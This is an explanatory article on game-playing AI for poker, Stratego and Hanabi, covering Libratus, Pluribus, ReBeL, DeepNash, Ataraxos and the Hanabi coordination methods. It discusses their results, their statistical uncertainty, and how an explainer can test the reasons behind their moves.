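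**Libratus** faced four specialists over 20 days in January 2017. It used a detailed blueprint for most of the first two betting rounds and safe subgame solving from the third onwards. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus always solved a subgame to the end of the hand, which would have taken too long in earlier rounds. When an opponent made a bet whose size was not in the subgame, Libratus added that size and solved again instead of rounding to the nearest one. In a small test game, this reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119.

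Each night, Libratus calculated responses to some of the opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most. Its strategy therefore changed during the match, so an explanation has to specify which day's strategy it describes. Libratus also varied the bet sizes it considered from hand to hand, so that its opponents had to keep adapting. An unusual bet size might therefore reflect the sizes Libratus considered in that hand more than the cards it held.

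Libratus finished ahead of each of the four specialists, but the individual results were less certain than the total. Brown and colleagues reported that it beat Dong Kim, the most successful of the four, by 29, with an uncertainty of 78.

**Pluribus** extended the approach to six players. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they calculated its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, for an estimated $144. During a hand, Pluribus looks a limited distance ahead, then assumes that each player can continue with the blueprint or with one of three versions of it, which favour folding, calling and raising respectively. An overly predictable strategy would do badly in this calculation because an opponent could choose the continuation that exploits it.

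Pluribus first calculates how it would act with every hand it could have, then samples an action for the hand it actually holds. This lets it balance bluffs against bets with strong hands, as in Kuhn poker.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for DeepStack or Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a win. They found that if Pluribus had no advantage over the five professionals, it would have had a 2.8% chance of winning by at least as much as it did. A two-tailed test, which also checks for a loss, would roughly double that probability to just above the usual 5% threshold. In the other experiment, Pluribus beat Darren Elias by 40, with a standard error of 22, and Chris Ferguson by 25, with a standard error of 20. The result against Ferguson alone was not statistically significant.

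ReBeL uses search during training as well as play. Like DeepStack, it has a network that estimates the value of hands from both players' ranges, but it trains this network on situations that arise in self-play. When Brown and colleagues trained a version on random ranges in a simplified form of hold'em, it learned nothing useful. ReBeL also uses less specialist knowledge of poker than earlier programs.

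To avoid being exploited during a game, ReBeL stops its search at a random iteration and assumes that all players follow the strategies from that iteration. In rock-paper-scissors, one search might therefore recommend playing rock every time, but different searches will recommend different actions, so the overall frequencies can still be correct. An explainer who ran the search only once could mistake a mixed strategy for a fixed choice, and would have to repeat the search many times to see the real frequencies.

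### Why guarantees weaken with more than two players

If the players alternate positions in a two-player game with opposed goals, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. An explainer can therefore justify a bluffing frequency on the grounds that it limits what any opponent can win. The guarantee holds even if the game has many equilibria and the players calculate their equilibrium strategies separately.

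With three or more players, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. If the ring is a clock face, three players spaced evenly at 12, 4 and 8 are in equilibrium, and so are three players at 1, 5 and 9. But if one player follows the first arrangement and takes 12 while another follows the second and takes 1, they end up next to each other, which is not an equilibrium.

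A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can lose if two opponents change their strategies together. In poker, a weak player's mistakes can also benefit one opponent more than another.

With more than two players, CFR's average strategy is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. CFR still eliminates actions that always do worse than an alternative, including those that do so only after players have stopped using other bad actions. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently rather than to reach an equilibrium. An explainer can say that Pluribus's bluffing frequency emerged from self-play and worked against professionals, but not that no opponent could exploit it. Researchers are still working on safe solving for more than two players, as in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026).

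### Poker solving in 2025 and 2026

CFR remains central to poker research, and much recent work aims to make it faster. *GPU-CFR* (2026) claims an 80-fold speed-up on graphics processors, and *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) divides the work among processors so that a program can run CFR during play. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) combines a faster form of CFR with neural networks.

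*PokerSkill* (2026) calls GTO Wizard the strongest current benchmark for heads-up no-limit hold'em. The paper reports that GTO Wizard beat Slumbot, an older competition champion, by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 thousandths, but the two tests may have used different versions of Slumbot or different conditions.

Wang and colleagues describe a shift towards learning poker with solvers, which they call "silent oracles".

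### What these programs reveal to an explainer

For a given situation, an explainer can extract the program's ranges, the value of each possible hand, and how often the strategy takes each action with that hand. The explainer can use these numbers to help test a proposed reason for an action. If someone says the program calls because the opponent bluffs often, the explainer can remove the bluffs from the opponent's range, rerun the calculation and see whether the program still calls.

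Even an exact calculation may not give every hand a single correct value. Brown and colleagues point out that a subgame between two players with opposed goals has one overall value for each player, but the values of individual hands can depend on which equilibrium the players follow. For example, a pair of queens might be worth three big blinds in one equilibrium and a different amount in another.

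The numbers do not include a short reason that applies to new situations. If a player holds the same two cards, with the same five on the table, after a different sequence of bets, the ranges are different and the best action may be too. Regret totals show that an action did better or worse than the alternatives over many iterations, but not which feature of the situation made the difference or whether it would matter in another hand. An explainer has to propose a general reason and test it on situations other than the ones that suggested it.

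### Lessons from how Pluribus plays

People can learn from how a program plays without seeing its calculations. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the team kept Pluribus's code private because it could harm online poker, but players could still study its strategies. Brown and Sandholm compare two of Pluribus's playing patterns with conventional poker wisdom.

Limping means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising or folding. Human experts generally consider it a mistake, except for the player who has already paid the small blind, the smaller forced bet, and needs to add only half as much as the others. Pluribus tried limping early in self-play but gradually stopped, except from the small blind. This supports the conventional advice, since Pluribus learned without human game data. But it does not prove that limping is always wrong, because CFR can phase out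 an action that would do well against different opponents.

A player makes a donk bet by ending one betting round with a call and then opening the next round with a bet. In its announcement of Pluribus, Carnegie Mellon University says that most human players avoid donk bets and see them as weak. Pluribus makes them far more often than professionals do.

The high frequency of Pluribus's donk bets is evidence against a rule never to make them, but it doesn't show when to make one. Someone who copied the frequency but chose the wrong hands could easily play worse than before. To learn more, a player would have to compare the hands and shared cards where Pluribus makes donk bets with those where it checks, then see whether the pattern holds in new games.

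## How Stratego programs play when the hidden arrangements cannot be listed

Poker programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL calculate with both players' full ranges, which is practical with 1,326 starting hands. A Stratego range would have more than 10^33 entries at the start of a game. At a billion entries a second, a computer would need more than two million times the age of the universe to read them all once.

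Sokota and colleagues trace the difficulty to a step that the strongest poker programs share, which is to convert poker into a game where the players' ranges are public. This game is like the version with a referee, in which players announce what they would do with every hand. The conversion takes more computation as the number of possible hands grows. A Stratego player would have to announce a probability for each move with each of the 10^33 arrangements.

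The number of possibilities falls as battles reveal pieces. If five enemy pieces remain hidden and all are of different types, a program could easily list the 120 ways to assign the types. But it may have to play hundreds of moves before it reaches such a position.

### DeepNash

DeepMind's program DeepNash chose its moves without estimating the hidden pieces. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, argue that such estimates would be ineffective or even impossible early in the game, when there is little information about the enemy pieces. They also avoided tree search because Stratego has too many possible continuations. A single network turned what the player had seen into a probability for each legal move.

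CFR averages its strategies because self-play can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash dealt with the same problem through a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which repeats three steps:

1. **Change the reward.** The program keeps a reference policy. A player pays a penalty for choosing a move more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent receives the same amount.
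2. **Learn to a fixed point.** The program plays against itself with the changed reward until its policy stops changing. The penalty makes the learning settle instead of circling.
3. **Update the reference policy.** The settled policy becomes the new reference, and the program returns to the first step.

The penalty for a move is η × log(p / r), where p is the move's current probability, r is its probability under the reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy plays a move 25% of the time and the current policy plays it 50% of the time, the penalty is about 0.69η. When a settled policy matches its reference policy, every penalty is zero, so the policy is also an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In a game as large as Stratego, a network can only approximate these steps, and the argument does not prove that nobody could exploit the finished program.

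Perolat and colleagues describe a bluff in which DeepNash used a Scout, a weak piece of rank 2, to chase an 8 that its human opponent had revealed. Only a 9 or a 10 beats an 8, and DeepNash had lost its 9. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the 10 and tried to lure it towards a Spy. DeepNash eliminated the Spy while risking only the Scout.

As with the jack in Kuhn poker, a full explanation of this bluff would include how often DeepNash chases in the same way with stronger pieces. One game isn't enough to tell, but an explainer could investigate by giving the network the same position with a 10 in place of the Scout.

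In another game, DeepNash lost a 7 and an 8 early but located the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s. Its network estimated a 70% chance of winning, and DeepNash won. Perolat and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepNash values information, but the estimate alone doesn't show that the located pieces were the reason the network rated the position favourably. A direct test would be to hide those pieces again in the network's input and see how far the estimate falls.

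DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games its designers counted on the Gravon website in April 2022, and they reported that it ranked in the site's all-time top three. Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and only 25 people appear in its final ranking for that year. The opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and attack it repeatedly.

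At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the code for DeepNash no longer works, so it cannot play a match against its successor.

### How Ataraxos learns

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced that successor, Ataraxos, in November 2025 in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. They revised the paper under a new title in 2026, and Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that *Nature* published the study in its 1 October 2026 issue.

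Ataraxos learned without human games. It has three neural networks:

| Network | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The pieces placed so far | Probabilities for the next piece and for a win, draw or loss |
| Move | What the player has seen | Probabilities for each legal move and for a win, draw or loss |
| Belief | What the player has seen | Probabilities for the types of the hidden enemy pieces |

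The setup network fills the 40 squares one at a time, choosing each piece based on those it has already placed. The move network then plays both sides of the game. Both networks learn from the results, so each adapts to the other.

Ataraxos's training, like DeepNash's, penalizes the program for moving too far from a reference policy. Ataraxos's reference policy never changes. It picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The penalty and the size of the policy updates both start large and shrink during training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, and it stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. A separate term in the setup network's training encourages varied arrangements.

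The designers also chose the move network's inputs. For each piece, the input records whether it has threatened an enemy piece, retreated from a threat, or passed up a chance to attack. The input also includes the probability that each enemy piece is of each type, assuming that the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random. This calculation rules out Bomb and Flag for any piece that has moved, so the network did not have to learn that Bombs and Flags cannot move.

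A matching set of inputs gives the same probabilities for Ataraxos's own pieces, as seen by the opponent. The network therefore has an estimate of what the opponent could know about its pieces, but it may not use this estimate to decide what to conceal. Probes and related methods could test whether it does.

### Sampling arrangements and searching

The belief network makes test-time search possible without listing every arrangement. It trains on self-play games between the finished setup and move networks, and predicts one hidden piece at a time:

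P(z₁, z₂, ..., zₙ | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | z₁, x) × ... × P(zₙ | z₁, ..., zₙ₋₁, x)

Here x is everything the player has seen, and z₁ to zₙ are the types of the hidden pieces. The program draws a type for one piece, then uses that type when it draws the next, until it has a complete arrangement. It produces likely arrangements more often than unlikely ones.

Estimating each piece separately would not work as well. Suppose the opponent's only 10 must be one of two pieces, and both are equally likely. If the program drew their types independently, half of its arrangements would contain either two 10s or none.

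Before each move, Ataraxos takes these steps:

1. It draws a set of possible arrangements of the enemy pieces. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so with 20 legal moves it draws about 50 arrangements.
2. It tries each legal move with each arrangement and simulates 40 moves of play. The first is the move under consideration, and the move network chooses the other 39 for both players.
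3. It uses the move network to estimate the result from each final position, then averages the estimates for each legal move.
4. It raises the probabilities of moves with higher averages, then draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

The last step is one more policy update of the kind used in training, but it affects only the current decision. If q is a move's average value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the new probability is proportional to:

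(e^q × r^α × p^β)^(1 / (α + β))

Here p is the probability that the move network assigns to the move, and r is the probability that the random reference policy assigns to it. The settings α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 control how close the search stays to each policy.

For example, suppose there are two legal moves, equally likely under the reference policy. The move network assigns the first a probability of 60% and the second 40%, but their estimated values from the simulations are 0.10 and 0.12. After the update, the program chooses the first move 37% of the time and the second 63%, so the small difference in value makes the second move more likely without ruling out the first.

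An explanation of a move therefore needs both the simulated values and the network's original probabilities. Saying that the program chose the move that did best in the simulations would leave out those probabilities, and would be false whenever the random draw selected another move. In the program's main match, the search averaged 1.26 seconds per move on one H100, a graphics processor for AI work.

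### Results against people

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles. It won 15, lost one and drew four, scoring 85% if a draw counts as half a win. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* lets readers watch all 20 games.

The match took place online over three weeks, so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who also worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program.

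If each of the 16 decisive games had been a fair coin toss, Ataraxos would have had a probability of about 0.00026 of winning at least 15. Sokota and colleagues, who report this figure, caution that it assumes the games were independent and the chances stayed the same, but Niemeijer was changing his play in response to earlier games. The match also tested only one opponent. At the 2025 World Championship in August, Ataraxos won 38 and lost two of its 40 demonstration games against attendees.

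Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos's setup and move networks on 16 H100s for a week, and its belief network on four H100s for four days. They estimate that this would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices. Their estimate for DeepNash is $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on one of its designers' recollection that training took two to three months. The number of games, about 160 million for Ataraxos and 5.5 billion for DeepNash, is a firmer comparison.

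The team also trained a version for Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side. The belief network was not ready when those matches began, so the move network first played without search. Each series had 50 games.

| Opponent (world rank) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
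| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

If the decisive games were again independent coin tosses, Ataraxos would have had less than a 0.0013% chance of a combined record this good. The first series against Niemeijer by itself is much weaker evidence, since two equal players could easily produce a 26–21 result.

The same techniques also set new records in Hanabi.

### What the learned belief contributes

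Sokota and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the search one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They measured playing strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the learned belief | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search with a uniform-policy belief | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
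| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The uniform-policy belief assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random. It still uses the rules and the pieces already revealed, so it excludes, for example, the possibility that a piece that has moved is a Bomb. But it does not account for the choices players tend to make. Comparing it with the learned belief shows how much Ataraxos gains from treating the opponent's behaviour as evidence.

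The learned belief adds 70 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 60% against the uniform version. The two confidence intervals overlap between 2177 and 2188, but this does not rule out a real difference. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 10 to 130 points. The learned belief probably helps, but the gain could be small.

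Even with the uniform-policy belief, search adds 53 points over the move network alone, and the two intervals do not overlap. Much of the benefit of search therefore comes from simulating continuations, even when the sampled arrangements ignore the opponent's habits. The move network may also add some knowledge of those habits to the search, because it learned from the same kind of games as the belief network.

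Removing the penalty for leaving the network's policy does far more damage, making the program 362 points weaker than it is with no search at all. In the example with two legal moves, setting β to zero would make the program choose the second move more than 99.99% of the time, based on a difference of only 0.02. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network, which plays both sides in the simulations, and that these quirks do not carry over to other opponents. An explanation that relied on the simulated values alone would have the same problem.

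In these comparisons, the team did not readjust the other settings after each change, so a version with the uniform-policy belief might do better with different ones. They also warn that Elo is an imperfect measure for Stratego, because random play can narrow the margins between players.

In the Barrage matches against Niemeijer, a human player, the program scored 55% without search and 67% with it, counting draws as half. With only two series of 50 games, the gap could be due to chance. Niemeijer had also learned something about the program's setups by the second series, which should have helped him.

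Those matches do show that a program can beat leading players without a separate belief network. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides similar evidence from an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. A single network, trained to choose moves and predict results, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The network receives recent changes in the opponent's total army and land, and could infer from them what the opponent is doing. It can use such information without producing a belief that an explainer can read.

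### What an explainer can inspect

Gabriele Farina, one of the designers of Ataraxos, says in RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* that people must be able to assess the basis of the model's decisions before anyone uses it in practice, and that there is still a long way to go.

An explainer can already estimate what the belief network predicts for a particular enemy piece by drawing many arrangements and counting how often the piece is a Bomb, a Scout or the 10. The explainer can also track the move network's predicted result through a game, as Sokota and colleagues do for the match against Niemeijer. A drop in the predicted chance of winning after a battle shows that the battle changed the network's evaluation, but not whether the lost piece or the revealed information mattered more.

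Setup frequencies are also available. For example, Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time. After the setup network finishes an arrangement, the program randomly decides whether to mirror it from left to right, so there is no strategic reason for the Flag to be on the left rather than the right.

Players who faced Ataraxos or studied its games described its style in other terms. They reported that:

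- its movements make its pieces hard to read
- its setups are less predictable than those of human players
- it places strong pieces near the front and the Flag in a back corner more often than people do
- it keeps its Scouts until later in the game
- it seldom uses some common bluffs, but tries others that people consider too risky
- it seems unusually lucky.

Researchers could check some of these impressions by counting how often the setup network places the Flag in a back corner and how long the Scouts survive in game records. To test whether Ataraxos is "hard to read", they could train one network to predict its hidden pieces from their movements and another to do the same for human players, then compare the errors. The impression of luck describes how it feels to play against the program and reveals little about how it chooses a move.

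The test could confirm that Ataraxos's pieces are hard to read, but it would not show why. Ataraxos is rewarded only for the result of the game, not for hiding information. It could learn to move weak and strong pieces alike because doing so wins games. But the penalty during training also pulls its policy towards random moves, which could make the pieces harder to read whether or not this helps it win. To separate the two causes, an explainer could make the policy more predictable in selected positions and measure how much a well-prepared opponent gains.

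### Whose play the belief network describes

Bayes' rule requires knowing the opponent's strategy, and the belief network learned from games Ataraxos played against itself. If the network gives a piece a 67% chance of being the 10, that estimates how often such a piece would be the 10 in self-play. The true figure may be different against a person.

Suppose an unknown piece chases an 8, and that before the chase it was equally likely to be a 10 or a Scout. If Ataraxos would make this chase with 80% of its 10s and 40% of its Scouts, the chance that the piece is a 10 rises to 67%. A cautious human might chase with 80% of their 10s but only 10% of their Scouts, in which case the chance would rise to 89%. These numbers are invented, but players did report that Ataraxos makes bluffs that people avoid.

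The same problem can arise before any piece moves. Players reported that Ataraxos puts Bombs near the front more often than people do. A network trained on its games may therefore predict a Bomb too often when a human's front piece stays still.

In one experiment, the team trained Ataraxos with random setups instead of learned ones, and it improved much less. They attribute this partly to the weakness of random setups and partly to the move network learning bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces. Games between copies of Ataraxos are much longer than human games and end in a draw far more often.

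Sokota and colleagues tried to prepare the belief network for unfamiliar opponents with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout discourages the network from relying too heavily on narrow patterns, but it cannot teach the network about human habits, because every training game is self-play.

Ataraxos could have beaten Niemeijer even if its belief network did not predict his hidden pieces accurately, because a strategy close to equilibrium can do well in Stratego without an accurate model of the particular opponent. The search does not model him specifically either. It simulates his replies with Ataraxos's own move network.

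An explanation can fairly describe the network's output by saying "In self-play, a piece that behaved like this would be the 10 about two-thirds of the time", but "Niemeijer's piece was probably the 10" is a claim about a particular person and needs evidence from human games. Researchers could run the belief network on such games and compare its predictions with the players' actual pieces. If pieces given a 67% chance of being the 10 turned out to be the 10 in 89% of cases, the network's probabilities would overstate how often people bluff.

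## How Hanabi agents develop private codes

When a Hanabi agent trains by self-play, two copies of it can learn to give hints a meaning that no other player knows. Agents trained this way therefore often misjudge new partners. These mistakes directly hurt the agent's own score, because partners in Hanabi share a score. In Stratego, Ataraxos can beat a champion even if its belief network misjudges how often he bluffs.

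### How a hint acquires a private meaning

Suppose two copies of an agent start training with almost random play. The partner's newest card is playable 30% of the time, a successful play gains one point, and a failed play costs the equivalent of one point. Playing the newest card without any information then loses 0.4 points on average. From there, a code can develop in four steps:

1. By chance, the untrained network says "red" three times as often when the partner's newest card is playable as when it is not. By Bayes' rule, hearing "red" raises the probability that the card is playable from 30% to 56%.
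2. Playing the newest card after "red" now gains 0.125 points on average, so training makes the receiver do it more often.
3. A sender who sees a playable newest card now gains by saying "red", so training makes the hint more common in that situation and rarer in others.
4. "Red" becomes stronger evidence, the receiver follows it more often, and the two habits reinforce each other until "red" means "play your newest card".

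A "red" hint can come to mean "play your newest card" even when that card is not red, because the rules only require a red card somewhere in the partner's hand. If the agents' initial bias had favoured blue, or the oldest card, training would have strengthened that instead. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a similar example, in which "blue" means "play the first card from the left".

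The process can also stall when senders choose hints carelessly and receivers ignore them, because neither side gains by changing alone. Bard and colleagues identify this as an equilibrium that can be hard to leave during training. In 50 independent two-player runs of their main learning agent, about a third scored below 15 and no longer seemed to be improving.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, whose partner rules out every hand for which the agreed plan names a different action, learned a code like the one above. When it hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner next played the newest card more than 80% of the time. After "white" or "blue", the partner discarded the newest card in over a quarter of cases. Foerster and colleagues explain that the code is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, and the code makes it playable with a single hint. All their best agents used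 two colours for this purpose, though the rules give no reason to choose red and yellow.

### Why a new partner misreads the code

Researchers can partly decode an agent's hints by counting how often each move by its partner follows each hint. One agent that Bard and colleagues examined used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card for discarding. After a hint of any colour, the partner discarded that card 37% to 45% of the time, compared with 10% of turns overall. A second agent, produced by the same training method, used the colour of the hint to show which card to play.

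If the first agent says "green" to get the second to discard a useless card, the second may instead play a card that does not fit and lose a life, and the game ends when the team has lost three. The first agent then has to interpret a move that its usual partner would never have made, and it may respond wrongly too.

In an early test, Bard and colleagues ran 1,000 two-player games with each pairing of ten of these separately trained agents. *A Cooperative Benchmark* reports that agents averaging over 23 points in self-play fell to 2 or 3 with their new partners, though the paper describes the self-play scores less precisely, as 20 or more. A simple program that gives random hints averages 5.1, so the trained agents' codes did more harm than hints with no intended meaning. Mixed teams of four also did badly.

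Hand-written agents can have the same problem. SmartBot, a program that tracks what each player could know, assumes that its partners follow its own rules. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their learning agents, it crashed because the partners made moves that it assumed nobody would make. After simple repairs, the pairs scored zero.

Separate training does not always produce different codes. Rainbow, another agent in the same study, learned nearly the same strategy in every run. It hints a rank, usually to mean that the newest card is playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this is partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. Rainbow scored 20.64 in two-player self-play, while the agent with a longer memory scored 22.73.

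### The Action Decoders

The random actions that agents try during training make their hints less informative. Suppose an agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it considers best. If it has n actions available, the partner should use these probabilities in Bayes' rule:

P(action | h) = (1 − ε) + ε / n, if the action is the agent's best choice with hand h in view

P(action | h) = ε / n, otherwise

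Suppose an agent with 20 available actions prefers to say "red" in only one kind of situation, which arises 5% of the time. If the agent never acts at random, a partner who hears "red" can be certain of that situation. If it acts at random with probability ε = 0.1, the partner can be 90.5% sure, and with ε = 0.5, 52.5% sure.

The Bayesian Action Decoder avoids the loss by sharing the random seed that selects its plan. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found an easier way. On each turn of training, their agent produces two actions. It plays the first, which may be random. The second is the one it currently considers best, and its partner receives that action as an extra input. The partner can therefore learn what the agent's choices imply about the cards while the agent continues to experiment. After training, the agent stops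 taking random actions, so the move its partner sees is always the one it considers best, and the extra input is redundant.

In two-player self-play, the Bayesian version scored 23.917 under the published rules, or 24.174 if a team keeps its points after losing its third life. The best version of the Simplified Action Decoder scored 24.08 under the published rules. With three, four and five players, its best scores were 23.93, 23.81 and 23.01.

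Both methods help a partner infer the cards from an action, but only if the partner knows the policy behind it, as copies of the same agent do. Neither method penalises a code that depends on this knowledge, and clearer signals during training make such a code easier to learn. In cross-play, where each agent plays with partners from other training runs, the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 2.52 points.

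### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured that drop and proposed a remedy. They illustrated the remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9.

Two copies of an agent trained by self-play will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point. But another pair may settle on a different one, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. Without an agreement, agents that haven't trained together can identify only the lever worth 0.9 points.

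Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. If J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂, self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-Play instead looks for the pair that maximises:

average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

Here Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after applying one of them, φ. In Hanabi, these relabellings are the ways to rearrange the five colours. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives their number as 5!, or 120.

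The program randomly relabels the colours for each player at the start of every training game. One player may see red where the other sees green, both on the cards and in the hints. A hint still identifies the same cards, because their colours change along with the word. But a code in which only "red" means "play your newest card" fails, because when one player hints "red", the other sees it as red in only one game in five.

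Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
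| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores differ by nearly 20 points. The prediction task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, although it was not designed to prevent private codes. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints and on confident predictions.

One of the original agents used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents such codes, but not codes that treat all colours alike. One of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code works equally well under all 120 relabellings of the colours, but a new partner would still have no way to guess it.

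The agents also tend to favour ranks, which training does not relabel because a 1 has to be played before a 2. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), they usually point out a playable card by its rank, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. This helps the agents work with each other, but a partner who uses colours to point out playable cards may not understand their hints.

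Someone must also supply Other-Play with the list of relabellings. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a method that learns a wider set of equivalences, including some that are not simple relabellings. Agents trained with eleven of these averaged 23.59 when a randomly chosen equivalence transformed the partner's policy. That test resembles the training, so it is weaker evidence than a score with an unfamiliar partner.

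### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions. The method starts with a fixed policy, π₀, and trains a new one, π₁. At every decision, the agent interprets all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, but expects all players to follow π₁ from then on.

Let B₀ be the belief about the hidden cards that follows from this interpretation. The value Q(a) of an action is the average score over hands drawn from B₀ if the player takes action a and everyone then follows π₁. The new policy is:

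π₁(a) = exp(Q(a) / T) / (sum of exp(Q(b) / T) over all available actions b)

The number T controls how random the policy is. As it approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest value.

At level 1, π₀ chooses at random without regard to the cards. The probability of an action is then the same whatever the hidden hand is, so Bayes' rule leaves only the literal information. A level 1 agent may infer that:

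- the cards a hint points out have the named colour or rank, and the others do not
- it cannot hold cards that it can already see elsewhere
- its partner will use this information sensibly on later turns.

A level 1 agent cannot infer from its partner's choice of hint that a card is playable, or infer anything from the absence of a hint. Early in a game, a person told that one card is red may take it to be the red 1. A level 1 agent knows only that the card is one of ten red cards, three of which are 1s, so it would put the probability of a red 1 at about 30% before counting the cards it can see. It can still choose its own hints for a purpose, because it expects its partner to act on their literal content.

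Level 2 uses the level 1 policy instead of the random one, level 3 uses the level 2 policy, and so on. A level 2 agent can therefore learn from its partner's choices. If the partner passes up an action that looks useful, the agent can infer that the partner has seen a card that makes the action less useful.

A private code cannot form at level 1 because of how the agent is trained. A belief network first learns from games played by π₀. For each decision, the program then draws an imagined hand from that network, applies the agent's action to it, and simulates the partner's reply. Suppose the real partner said "red" because the newest card was playable. The program draws the imagined newest card as if the partner had chosen "red" at random, so playing it fails as often as it would without the code, and training does not reward the agent for following the code.

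In principle, separate runs from the same π₀ also reach the same policy. On the last turn, the best action depends only on B₀, which is fixed. This determines the value of each action on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn, so an accidental preference in one run cannot become a rule. The proof applies to games in which players take turns, and neural networks only approximate its result.

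A small game shows the difference from self-play. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also withdraw for a small fixed reward. Self-play agents use the light and earn 10 points when they play with themselves, but half the pairs of separately trained agents disagree about what the light means and lose 10. Level 1 agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points with any partner trained in the same way.

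The table gives two-player Hanabi results from the same study. Clone Bot is a network that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate human games from an online board game site.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
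| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The agents in the first row have a different network design, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. Among the rest, level 1 has the lowest self-play score, 20.92 points, but does better than Other-Play with the human-like partner. Its self-play score indicates how well players can do without conventions. Both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. For another 28%, only the rank was known, and in the cases that Hu and colleagues inspected, the card was safe to play whatever its colour.

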